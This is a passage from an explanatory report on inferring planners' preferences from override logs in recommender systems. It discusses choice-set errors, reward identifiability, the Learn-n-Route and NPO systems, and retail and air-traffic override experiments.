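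|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +1.15 | +0.2 to +2.1 | −1.39 |
| 100 | +1.15 | +0.7 to +1.6 | −1.39 |
| 400 | +1.15 | +0.9 to +1.4 | −1.39 |

If the log recorded the closures, the program could exclude those 70 mornings and use the other 30. She chose the punctual plan on 24 of them and the later one on six, which gives the correct estimate of −1.39. The interval is wide (about −2.3 to −0.5), but these 30 mornings are more useful here than 400 logged with the wrong alternatives.

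Freedman and colleagues studied such errors by simulating a person and a robot in small grid worlds, where the robot had to infer how much the person minded crossing lava. Some differences between the two choice sets made the robot overconfident, and others made it underconfident. In every category the median loss of performance was zero, because the robot's mistaken belief often led it to the same route. In the worst category, as with the closed bridge, the best option existed only in the robot's assumptions, and the person had also passed over options that the robot left out. The average loss there was about nine times that of the next-worst category, because the robot sometimes inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

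Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. This helps at the depot. If the program also assumes the five-hour plan was available every morning, choosing two late hours no longer looks like a preference for lateness, and the estimate becomes −0.42, which has the right sign but is less than a third of the true size. A large assumed set also misled the robot in the peanut example, so the advice reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. All the evidence comes from simulations, mostly with randomly generated choice sets, which they acknowledge are not a realistic model of people.

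### The same signal from different people

If a depot has two planners, one may reject only plans that she thinks will fail, while the other changes something in every plan before he runs it. A program that pools their entries will give his small edits the same weight as her rejections.

Interaction-grounded learning, which researchers were applying to recommenders by 2023, tries to infer what each person's signals mean instead of fixing their meaning beforehand. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) explains it with a dog that wags its tail when happy and a cat that wags its tail when angry. The method assumes that an action chosen at random will rarely please anyone, so a rare reaction probably marks something special. A later version, IGL-P, uses some labelled examples to tell whether a rare reaction means delight or annoyance,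 and learns which reactions are rare for each kind of user. Its developers tested it on image recommendations for Windows users and on data about Facebook readers, who used emoji reactions differently depending on which news pages they followed.

This method is harder to apply to planning. It works best when the software can try many different actions and observe the reactions, but a depot can't send out random delivery plans to see which ones its planner dislikes. The method also needs each person's signals to depend consistently on what that person wants. The Shannon controllers' responses to their own solutions suggest that this is only roughly true, even of trained professionals.

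### What a log entry would need to contain

To make Tuesday's override interpretable, the depot's entry would have to include the two plans, every other plan on the screen, the order in which they appeared, and any closed roads or absent drivers that ruled a plan out that morning. If the planner sketched her own plan before she saw the recommendation, the entry should include that sketch, because it would supply the missing *c* and show how much the recommendation had influenced her choice.

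The entry should also record which planner decided, how long the plan was on the screen, how much other work was waiting, and whether she had to supply a replacement before the software would let her reject the plan. A stated reason would also help, and a later section covers how to ask for one.

It would be useful to record agreement separately from acceptance, as in the air traffic study, where controllers rated each suggestion from 1 to 100. But even ratings may not reveal reluctant acceptances. In the follow-up, the experienced controllers generally gave high ratings, although two of them admitted accepting suggestions they disagreed with. The log also can't show how consistent a planner is unless it includes her answers to the same situation on more than one occasion. An ordinary depot will get these repeats only by chance unless it arranges them.

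## When does the system learn a planner's habits instead of the planner's goals?

Even a log that records every alternative and every closed road can leave it unclear why the planner chose one plan over another. Suppose the depot planner cares only about lateness. Her drivers are quickest in the areas they know, so in every pair of plans in her log, the punctual plan also keeps the drivers in their usual areas. The other plan moves them to different areas and is an hour late. She picks the punctual plan 80 times out of 100.

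The program must estimate two weights, the penalty *a* for a late hour and the value *b* of usual areas. The two plans always differ in reward by *a* + *b*, and her choices imply that this sum is 1.39. Any split of the 1.39 between lateness and usual areas fits her choices equally well, even one that puts all of it on a single weight.

A common way to break such ties is a squared penalty, which favors small weights by adding a small multiple of *a*² + *b*² to the loss. When the sum of the two weights is fixed, the penalty is smallest when they are equal, so the program sets each to 0.69.

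This does no harm until a road closure makes deliveries an hour late if drivers keep their usual areas. The punctual plan now moves drivers out of those areas and scores 0. The plan that keeps them there gains 0.69 for the usual areas and loses 0.69 for the delay, so it also scores 0. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance that the planner will choose the punctual plan, when the planner would still choose it 80% of the time. A firm that had tested its recommender only on ordinary mornings would have found its predictions accurate.

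About 20 mornings with the road closed would give the firm an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 50%. But this helps only if her choices on those mornings reflect what she values. She may keep the drivers in their usual areas because she has done so for years, even though she would agree, if asked, that punctuality matters more. The program would then increase the weight on usual areas, and data from more closed-road mornings would make that estimate more certain without correcting it.

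### Why more observation doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves the impossibility result mentioned earlier, that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's reward function and their way of deciding, which includes all their biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable way of deciding. The proof is short because one possible way of deciding is to ignore the reward and do whatever the person was observed to do. The proof assumes that the software already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

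It might seem that the simplest explanation should win. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argued that this doesn't work either. For a planner who keeps drivers in their usual areas even when that makes deliveries late, the possible explanations include these:

- She wants punctual deliveries, but custom sometimes gets in the way.
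- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and succeeds.
- She wants late deliveries, but her way of deciding is the reverse of the one in the first explanation, so she acts in the same way.

The explanations in which she only follows a routine, or succeeds perfectly at what she wants, are about as simple as an explanation can be, because they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. The sensible explanation, in which custom gets in the way of her goals, is probably longer, since it has to specify when this happens and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments that it is longer and call this a conjecture. The explanation in which she wants late deliveries is about as simple as the sensible one.

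Yet a colleague might recognise the habit straight away. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do this because they share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that nobody can learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Somebody has to give the software similar assumptions. The depot manager could, for example, tell the program that usual areas have no value in themselves. The program would then assign the whole 1.39 to lateness. If customers do value seeing the same driver, the instruction is wrong, and the manager couldn't discover the mistake from the log of choices.

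### How much harm a wrong assumption does

The logistic formula already makes an assumption of this kind, that the planner's mistakes are random. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows when such an assumption is harmless, given unlimited data. If the person takes the best option more often than any other, and takes every other option at least occasionally, a program using the logistic formula will still identify the best option. A planner who picks the best plan 60% of the time, whether it is better by a minute or by three hours, doesn't fit the formula, but the program would still learn which plan is best. If the formula is wrong only about how consistent the planner is, the program will rank all the options correctly.

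This guarantee doesn't apply if habit leads the planner to choose the worse plan more often than the better one. If she keeps her drivers in their usual areas on most mornings when a road is closed, even though that is the worse plan, the program will learn that it is the best one.

Skalse and Abate also found that even a correct model of the person can't guarantee that a reward function learned in one environment will identify the best actions in another where the same actions have different effects, such as after a road closure. They note that their negative results may not hold for restricted reward functions, and the depot's has only two weights. The depot's program went wrong for the simpler reason that lateness and usual areas never varied separately in the log.

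Researchers disagree about how quickly errors in the model of the person increase the error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They tested their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward.

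Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward as the numerical distance between two reward functions. By that measure, a penalty of 0.01 per late hour is very close to a bonus of 0.01, although the two rank punctual and late plans in opposite orders. Penalties of 1 and 100 are far apart, although they rank the plans identically. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank plans the same way, which is more useful to a firm that will choose plans by their scores.

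They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function. In the depot's log, every split of the 1.39 fits equally well, so the reassuring result doesn't apply there.

Better models of how people decide would still help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests drawing on behavioural psychology, but says that no realistic model will ever be free of error. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper says narrow domains may be an exception. One depot's work may be narrow enough, but these papers don't test that.

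### Learn-n-Route

Learn-n-Route, the routing software that Canoy and colleagues built for a small transport company, learns from its planners' past plans. It counts how often each stop followed each other stop and converts the counts into probabilities. If vans leaving the bakery went to the school on eight days and to the pharmacy on two, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The software then gives each leg of a route a weight equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, here 0.22 for the school and 1.61 for the pharmacy. An ordinary route solver minimises the total weight, as it would minimise kilometres, to find the most probable set of routes given the company's history. The software also adds a small amount to every count so that legs nobody has driven remain possible.

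In its pure form, this method rewards a plan for resembling what the planners did before. This is close to explaining a planner's choices by assuming that she wants to do exactly what she does.

Canoy and colleagues tried several ways of weighting older plans, including equal weights, weights that rise steadily with time, and weights based on how many stops a past day shares with today. Exponential weights matched the planners' routes best. They give the latest plan 0.7, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.063. The company's data were grouped by weekday, so a Tuesday's routes depended mostly on the previous Tuesday's. Exponential weights also adjusted fastest when the number of daily stops fell from about 35 to 25. But with weights this steep, one improvised plan can dominate the following week's proposal.

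The researchers tested the software on 49 days, training it each time only on earlier plans. They counted the stops it put on a different route than the planners had, and the legs in the planners' routes that it left out. They also combined the probabilities from past routes with probabilities based on distance.

| Weight on past routes | Stops on a different route | Planners' legs left out | Average distance |
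|---|---|---|---|
| None (shortest distance) | 43.7% | 73.8% | 395 km |
| 10% | 25.6% | 29.1% | 402 km |
| 20% | 19.7% | 22.5% | 413 km |
| 100% | 17.0% | 19.5% | 421 km |
| Planners' own routes | 0% | 0% | 412 km |

Even a small weight on past routes brought the software's plans much closer to the planners', which would matter to a planner who has to correct them by hand. But similarity doesn't show that a plan is good. Copying a leg of a route raises the similarity score equally whether the planners chose that leg for a good reason or out of habit, and any improvement on their routes lowers the score.

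When the software relied entirely on past routes, its routes were 2% longer than the planners', so it copied the legs of their routes without fully copying their care about distance. Canoy and colleagues warn about mere mimicry and recommend a 20% weight on past routes, which produces routes that match the planners' average distance. This is a sensible compromise, but it treats the planners' distance as the standard. The shortest-distance routes were 17 km shorter than the planners', and the study can't show whether the extra distance served customers and drivers or was only a habit.

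Canoy and Guns found that these planners often reuse old plans, which also makes similarity easier to achieve. If a planner starts from last Tuesday's routes, software that gives those routes heavy weight will predict her choices well, whether or not the routes were good. The study didn't report outcomes such as lateness, overtime and complaints, which the company would need to judge the routes' quality.

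### Personal advice for air traffic controllers

MAHALO, a European research project, compared advice in a controller's own style with advice that ignored controllers' preferences. The project's guidelines (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*) give the number of operational controllers as 36 in one place and 35 in another. Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed the results of 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*).

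The controllers first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand, six versions of each of six situations. Four to six weeks later, they returned to two of the situations, this time with software advising them which aircraft to turn and how far. Some of the advice came from a model trained on the controller's own solutions, some from a model trained on the whole group's solutions, and some from a program that minimised unsafe approaches and detours without using any controller's data. The controllers could accept the advice, alter it or, in Sweden, reject it.

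Controllers didn't consistently prefer personal advice, which matched their own style. In one of the two Italian conflicts, they agreed most with the optimised advice, and in the other they didn't clearly favour any type. In one Swedish conflict, they rated personal and optimised advice above group advice. In the other, they rated personal and group advice above optimised advice.

The result from the first Italian conflict is odd because, when the advice came with no added explanation, controllers also rated the personal version as less similar to their own solution than the optimised version was. This is probably because the personal models were poor. The project had too little data to train them, so the researchers wrote them by hand from patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much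 distance they left. Some controllers may also have preferred a solution that differed from the ones they habitually produced. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early and left less distance between the aircraft than most personal advice, while in Sweden it came late and left more. Controllers generally responded better to the optimised advice when it left about as much distance as they normally did, although many of the comparisons were not statistically significant and one showed the opposite.

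MAHALO measured how controllers responded to the advice, so its results don't show whether following their preferences made traffic safer or more efficient. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that imitating individuals could make the whole system perform worse, and recommend checking personalised advice against performance targets even when controllers are consistent.

### One planner's model or everyone's

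Six solutions per conflict is very little data, but a new planner at the depot would have no more after her first week. Suppose the true weight she gives to an hour's lateness is 1.39. With 20 choices between a punctual plan and one that is an hour late, the estimate of that weight has a standard error of about 0.56. A precise average from many colleagues would be a better guess unless her own weight differed from theirs by more than about 0.56. With 200 choices, or about nine months of daily plans, the standard error falls to 0.18, and smaller personal differences become worth modelling.

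In an earlier experiment by van Rooijen and colleagues, summarised by Westin and colleagues, personal models predicted the solutions of 12 novices better than group models did. The personal models worked best for participants who solved conflicts consistently. But consistency also makes a habit easy for a model to learn. If a planner always sends the same driver north, a personal model will predict that choice accurately whether or not there is still a good reason for it.

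Pooling data from several planners can dilute one person's habits, but it doesn't remove habits they all share, such as those learned from the same predecessor. Pooling may also produce advice that suits nobody, for example when half the planners serve the furthest customers first and the other half serve them last.

Staff turnover adds a further problem. If a planner leaves after nine months and her successor works for three, three quarters of an equally weighted log still reflects the person who left. Learn-n-Route's steepest weighting would reduce the predecessor's share to under 3% after three of the successor's plans for a given weekday. It would also discard most of what the predecessor knew about customers and roads, which the successor may not have learned yet. Neither Learn-n-Route's developers nor the MAHALO team tested their software through a change of staff. (Pooling and discounting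 old data are also remedies, and a later section covers them.)

### The case for conforming

A firm may still be right to follow planners' habits to some extent, because a plan saves nothing if nobody uses it. In the experiment with disguised replays, controllers accepted their own past solutions more often than their colleagues'. In one of MAHALO's Swedish conflicts, controllers changed the advised separation by an average of 0.7 nautical miles when the advice was personal and 2.0 when it was optimised, and they responded faster to personal advice than to group advice.

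At the transport company, the shortest routes would save 17 km a day compared with the planners' own, and routes with a 10% weight on the past would save 10 km. If planners drive their own routes whenever they reject a proposal, the more familiar routes save more distance overall if they are accepted at least 1.6 times as often as the shortest ones. The study didn't measure acceptance, but a difference of that size is plausible because the shortest routes leave out three quarters of the legs the planners would have driven.

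Westin and colleagues argue that conformity makes most sense when time is short and people reasonably disagree about the best solution, because a controller who is disputing the software's advice has less capacity for the traffic. They see little reason to personalise where the objective is clear. They also suggest a hybrid in which each controller sets a few preferences, such as the distance to leave between aircraft, and the software optimises everything else. A depot could similarly let the planner set the value of keeping drivers in their usual areas. She would then have to state how many late hours she would accept in exchange, and her manager could ask her why.

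## How do planners' shortcuts get into the system, and how do they differ from local knowledge?

Suppose the depot's recommender proposes an early delivery to a bakery 20 times in a month. On four of those mornings, a street market blocks the bakery's road until noon, so the planner moves the delivery to the afternoon. On eight others, the road is clear, but she moves it anyway because the driver complains about starting there and she wants to avoid an argument. The bakery needs its flour in the morning, so on those eight days the firm delivers late for no good reason.

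The first four overrides use local knowledge, because the planner knew a relevant fact that the software lacked. The other eight are shortcuts that save her trouble but make deliveries less punctual. For all 12, the log shows only that the recommender proposed a morning delivery and the planner ran an afternoon one.

A program with no data on the market has to fit one preference to the whole month. If the planner had overridden only on market days, she would have kept the morning delivery 16 times out of 20, and the program would score it higher than the afternoon one by ln(16/4), or 1.39. With the shortcuts included, she kept it only eight times, so the program scores the afternoon delivery higher, by ln(12/8), or 0.41. The program then proposes afternoon deliveries every day. The planner has nothing left to override, so the log now records her shortcut as a series of acceptances.

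The firm could tell the two kinds of override apart by asking the planner for her reasons, although few planners will tell their manager in writing that they rejected a plan to avoid an argument. It could also look at outcomes, but it sees only the outcomes of plans it ran, so it would have to let some rejected proposals go ahead, preferably chosen at random. No depot would send a van up a closed road as an experiment, but retailers can run such tests more easily because a wrong price for a fortnight does limited damage.

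Whether an override counts as a shortcut or as local knowledge also depends on whose goal is used to judge it. The driver may object to the bakery because he has to unload heavy sacks alone in the dark. The override then protects him from a risk that the firm left out of its stated goal, and the planner is using local knowledge of that risk. The bakery's owner may disagree because the flour hasn't arrived. Judging overrides by the plan's stated goal is convenient, but a firm that has stated its goal badly will mistake some good decisions for shortcuts.

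### What happened when retailers blocked overrides

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a retailer of car replacement parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products.

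This is probably because a merchant's knowledge of local customers adds more for a new product, which has little sales history, than for a mature one, for which the tool already has plenty of data. The result doesn't show that merchants were saving effort on mature products, since they may have been sincerely wrong. Either way, a program that learned equally from all the overrides would learn the harmful ones along with the useful ones.

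*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Zalando's software sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can deepen it. A manager who specialises in men's outdoor sportswear, for example, may notice that a style is going out of fashion before the sales data show it. But managers always choose one discount for all countries, even where demand differs, because this saves a lot of work when the average category has about 39,000 products. A single deeper discount can therefore combine local knowledge about the product with a shortcut that ignores differences between countries.

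In the first experiment, the researchers ranked proposed overrides by comparing the software's predicted profit margin at the manager's price with its predicted margin at its own price. They took the worse half, covering about 33,000 products, and blocked a random selection of these overrides for 15 days without telling the managers. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because these products made very little profit at the managers' prices.

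The second experiment covered 650,000 products and ran for 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. For products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not clearly change overall. Blocking the half of overrides with the higher predicted quality reduced profit, while blocking the other half appeared to raise it, though that increase could be due to chance.

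So Zalando could partly predict which overrides would be profitable without asking anyone for reasons. The software's own forecast could identify good overrides, even though local knowledge is by definition what the software lacks. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the profitable overrides were often prices that the forecast also favoured but that fixed safety limits on price changes had ruled out. If so, the managers contributed the confidence to go beyond a limit.

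The first experiment also shows that whether an override looks like a good decision depends on the goal. The managers' discounts brought in far more revenue but far less profit, so a manager with a sales target would defend an override that an accountant would block. Profit over 15 days also leaves out what the unsold clothes will sell for at the end of the season.

### Shortcuts in Zara's clearance sales

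The way the fashion chain Zara runs its clearance sales makes one likely shortcut easy to identify. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied software that recommended weekly sale prices to the manager responsible for each country. The software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a two-country pilot. Zara tied managers' pay to revenue and expected them to follow the recommendations. In the winter sale of 2010, managers followed them for 61.0% of prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries.

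Before Zara's managers had the software, they cut a price when stock looked likely to outlast the sale or when they wanted to merge two price categories. Under Zara's rules, products that reach the same price during a sale must keep sharing a price until it ends, so every merger leaves one fewer price to set each week. The pilot had shown that merging categories too quickly loses revenue, but when managers overrode the software, they typically kept one fewer category than it recommended.

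In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra category in a product group made an override 2.6 percentage points more likely, while in franchise countries it made an override 1.5 percentage points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the franchise managers were leaving the harder problems to the software. Both groups may have been saving effort, the first by overriding recommendations and the second by accepting them, so a firm that inspects only its overrides would miss the second shortcut. A program trained on the first group's overrides would probably learn that fewer categories are better, although nobody at Zara had made that a goal.

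Zara later showed managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, but this made no clear difference. A year later, Zara added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year, and the share of prices that franchise managers accepted rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other countries.

An override based on a fact about local customers shouldn't depend on whether the screen shows last year's figure, so many of the overrides that disappeared were probably not based on local knowledge. This evidence is limited because Zara changed the screen for everyone at once and the managers in the comparison group had helped to design it. Revenue improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study can't show whether the extra acceptances caused this.

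### When learning from deviations pays

The best case for training on what people do instead of what they were told to do comes from Alibaba's warehouses, where software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that packers deviated on 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time on the whole.

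Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation from the software's packing instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer is unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly, for example because the items fit the box only in one awkward arrangement. Complexity deviations include shortcuts but also failed attempts to follow the instructions, so it would be unfair to attribute them all to laziness.

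The researchers trained a program to predict which packages would make a packer switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. For the targeted packages, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, puts the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

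This is a good argument for learning even from deviations that don't reflect better knowledge. A plan that people can't carry out isn't optimal in practice, and a slightly worse plan that they can follow may save time. The result is also stronger than a rise in acceptance would be, because packing time is an outcome.

An earlier version of the study notes that larger boxes have material and environmental costs. Software can make packers switch less often simply by proposing larger boxes from the start, so a firm that wants to save cardboard has to measure cardboard use as well as switches.

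Alibaba's experiment also tested only one improved version of the software, so it doesn't show what happens when a system retrains for years on people's responses to its own adjusted proposals.

### Where local knowledge is more likely

Overrides of demand forecasts are easier to judge than overrides of plans, because customers mostly buy the same amount whichever forecast the retailer uses. The retailer can compare both the system's forecast and the override with actual sales, except when the shelf runs empty and sales understate demand. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, made this comparison using 30 million forecasts from a large European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day in 2019.

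Planners made large upward adjustments more often than large downward ones, but the upward ones were often inaccurate and the downward ones were generally more accurate. On average, their adjustments did not improve accuracy. A program that treated each adjustment as a correction would therefore mostly learn to forecast too high.

Planners may make the upward adjustments to avoid being blamed for empty shelves, but the data can't confirm this. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research in which managers order too little because leftover stock feels worse than a missed sale. The size of a change doesn't reliably show whether it helped, since they also cite one study in which only small deviations helped and another in which only large ones did.

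Timing may be more informative. In a retail field experiment, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that human changes helped forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty high. This may be because planners react to random movements when short-term demand is volatile. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* points out that planners can still help when they know about a special event, such as a supplier's strike, that is missing from the software's data.

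Managers sometimes make better choices overall than the software does. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by their managers or by an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The managers presumably knew something useful about the cases or the analysts. But completion on time is a goal of the agency, and people living near a polluter may care more about how well the analyst handled the case.

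How good an override is also depends on who makes it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a related setting outside planning, in which judges decide on bail with advice from an algorithm. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. A log that pools everyone's overrides would mostly contain those made by the 90%.

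Still, a model trained on people's choices need not be worse than the people. Huelden and colleagues describe an experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, who built an automated version of salespeople from their past prices and found that its recommendations increased profits. One plausible reason is that such a model applies a salesperson's usual judgement more consistently than the salesperson does.

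### NPO

Most of these studies examined overrides without letting a system retrain on them. NPO, the recommender for data-centre engineers that Gaikwad and Doke developed at Microsoft, does retrain. For each type of situation, it stores a score *R* between 0 and 1 for its recommended action. After each response from an engineer, it moves the score part of the way towards a target *y*:

*R* ← *R* + η(*y* − *R*)

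The target is 1 if the engineer endorses the recommendation, 0 if the engineer overrides it, and a value in between if the engineer gives a neutral response or skips it. The learning rate η sets how far each response moves the score toward the target. With η at 0.2, one override lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.64, and a second lowers it to 0.51. A response about one type of link doesn't change the scores for other situations.

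NPO shows a recommendation only if its score is above a threshold, which it chooses from 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 by Thompson sampling. It counts the endorsements and overrides received under each threshold, draws a random endorsement rate for each one from the range that these counts make plausible, and uses the threshold with the highest draw. A threshold with a poor record is rarely chosen, but one with few trials has a wide range and is still chosen occasionally. The counts cover only recommendations that engineers saw, so a high threshold is not penalized for hiding useful ones.

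A separate set of safety rules filters every recommendation. NPO can't change these rules, but it can learn where engineers' practice differs from what the rules permit. In Gaikwad and Doke's example, policy allows engineers to remove a link when bandwidth is below a certain level, but they consistently refuse to at off-peak hours. NPO lowers its score for removals at those hours and stops irritating engineers with these recommendations.

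The engineers may have a good reason, such as backups that run at night, or the night shift may prefer to leave a tedious job to the day shift. NPO makes the same adjustment in both cases. The safety rules don't catch the shortcut either, because they only block forbidden actions, and leaving a faulty link in service may not be forbidden.

The evidence that NPO learns well comes from a simulation, in which a program generated the engineers' responses from an artificial set of true preferences. The simulated engineers overrode NPO wherever its score was far from the true one, and by design they never took a shortcut. Gaikwad and Doke also report results from real use, including a 33% reduction in average repair time and overrides of less than 1% of recommendations, but they don't describe a comparison group.

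NPO's measure of success, which Gaikwad and Doke call alignment loss, makes the low override rate hard to interpret. An override counts as 1, a neutral response as 0.5, a skipped recommendation as between 0.2 and 0.4, and an endorsement as 0. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, and the engineers override 40 of the bad ones and endorse everything else. The average loss is 0.040. If the engineers get busy and skip 30 of those 40, at 0.3 each, the loss falls to 0.019. If they instead endorse the 30 without reading them, it falls to 0.010. In both cases the system appears to have improved because the engineers object less often, although the recommendations are as bad as before.

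Gaikwad and Doke acknowledge that careless or manipulated feedback could reinforce bad behaviour. They assume feedback is trustworthy because data centres audit decisions and investigate failures. That assumption is more reasonable there than at a depot with one planner. They also sketch a proof that the loss falls to zero even with noisy feedback, but this can't hold in general. If engineers endorse the same recommendation 75% of the time, as the Shannon controllers did with their own solutions, the score settles around 0.75 and a quarter of the responses are still overrides.

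### Choices that score worse on a stated goal

A firm might hope to catch shortcuts by looking for overrides that make the plan worse on something the firm measures. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, studied the equivalent problem in language models trained with DPO, which learns directly from chosen and rejected answers. They define a conflict pair as one where the chosen answer scores worse than the rejected one on a separate criterion, such as correctness or length. Tuesday's override at the depot would be a conflict pair, since the planner chose a plan with three hours of expected lateness over one with an hour and a half.

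Each conflict pair tends to push the model towards answers that do worse on the criterion, and each of the other pairs tends to push it back. Liu and Yan varied the average weight that training gave to conflict pairs, from 0 (removing them) to 1 (ordinary DPO). The table shows two of their six datasets. In the first, people rated answers for helpfulness, and the criterion is length (shorter is better). In the second, the preferred answer to a school maths problem is the one with the more detailed explanation, and the criterion is the chance of a wrong answer (lower is better). The preferred maths answer was the incorrect one in 71% of pairs.

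| Average weight on conflict pairs | Helpfulness data: length in characters | Helpfulness data: probability of the chosen answer | Maths data: wrong answers | Maths data: probability of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,227 | 45.4% | 36.3% | 35.1% |
| 0 | 1,182 | 48.9% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 1,197 | 53.2% | 37.9% | 42.3% |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | 55.0% | 39.2% | 43.4% |
| 0.7 | 1,223 | 56.0% | 40.4% | 44.3% |
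| 1 | 1,247 | 56.6% | 42.2% | 45.3% |

The cost rose steadily with the weight in all five datasets where conflict pairs were common. Liu and Yan call this rise "constraint drift". In the sixth dataset, where only 2.5% of pairs were in conflict, the cost barely changed.

Removing the conflict pairs stopped the drift but also prevented the model from learning most of what it could have about people's preferences. On four of the datasets, the model kept only 7% to 41% of the gain from ordinary DPO. On the fifth, a set of summaries, it matched people's preferences less well than before training.

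Liu and Yan therefore propose keeping the conflict pairs at a reduced weight, which a firm can estimate before training:

weight = (total cost saved in the other pairs) / (total cost added in the conflict pairs)

If the result is 1 or more, the data should be self-correcting and ordinary DPO is enough. The full method also adjusts the training as it proceeds. In a separate comparison with ordinary DPO, it reduced drift by 68% on the helpfulness data but by only 7% on a dataset of calculations. All these measurements used the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of existing answers, mostly the training pairs, and no planners took part.

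The bakery example shows why the method may not work at a depot. The planner chose the afternoon delivery 12 times and the morning one eight times. If every switch to the afternoon adds the same number of late hours, the formula gives each of the 12 overrides a weight of 8/12. Together they then count as much as the eight acceptances, so the program rates the two delivery times equally. If the firm removes the overrides, the program learns that the morning is always better and sends the van to the closed road on market days.

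In the maths problems, a wrong answer is wrong whatever the person choosing it knew. At the depot, the cost is a forecast, and it is wrong on market days because the software has no data on the closed road. The four overrides that used local knowledge therefore look as costly as the eight shortcuts, and any weight based on the forecast won't distinguish them. A record of which mornings the road was closed would.

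## Why can the system drift when the planner's goals stay the same?

Even if a firm could tell every shortcut from every use of local knowledge, its recommendations might still change for no good reason, because the recommender influences which plans get into the log.

A retrained model can change even when the customers, the roads and the planner's goals all stay the same, because its own past proposals determined what data it received. This is a fault of the feedback loop. A model can also change because the work has changed, as when the depot takes on a customer who needs deliveries before seven, or because the planner's goals have changed, as when the firm signs a contract with penalties for lateness. In those two cases the recommendations ought to change, and the loop is not at fault.

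### Five tries each

Suppose the depot can serve its outlying villages first (a type X plan) or last (type Y). The planner would accept Y 70% of the time and X 60% of the time. The recommender has no data on this, so it proposes each type five times, and from then on proposes whichever has the better acceptance record.

By bad luck, the planner accepts Y only twice. The chance of two or fewer acceptances is 16%, so this result is not rare. She accepts X three times, as expected. X's record is now 60% and Y's is 40%, so the recommender proposes X the next morning, and her response changes only X's record. Y's record stays at two out of five until X's falls to 40%.

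That will probably never happen, because X's record tends towards its true rate of 60%. The chance that it ever falls as low as 40% is about 15%, mostly because X might be rejected several times in the first week. If it never falls that low, the depot keeps the worse type for good, which leads to about 25 extra rejections in a year of 250 working days. If 100 depots started with five tries of each type, X would be ahead in about 25 of them.

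This is exposure bias, the distortion that arises when the log holds reactions only to what the system chose to show. The recommender corrects its overestimates, because it keeps proposing the plans it overrates, but it doesn't correct its underestimates. If X had started with a lucky five acceptances out of five, the recommender would have kept proposing it and its record would have fallen towards 60%. A thousand more mornings would make the depot's estimate for X very precise but add no information about Y.

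NPO, the recommender for data-centre engineers, may have the same problem, because it hides recommendations that score below its threshold. In the earlier example, two overrides lowered a score from 0.80 to 0.51. A third would lower it to 0.41, below even the lowest threshold. Engineers would then never see that recommendation again, even if the overrides had a temporary cause, unless something other than their responses could raise its score.

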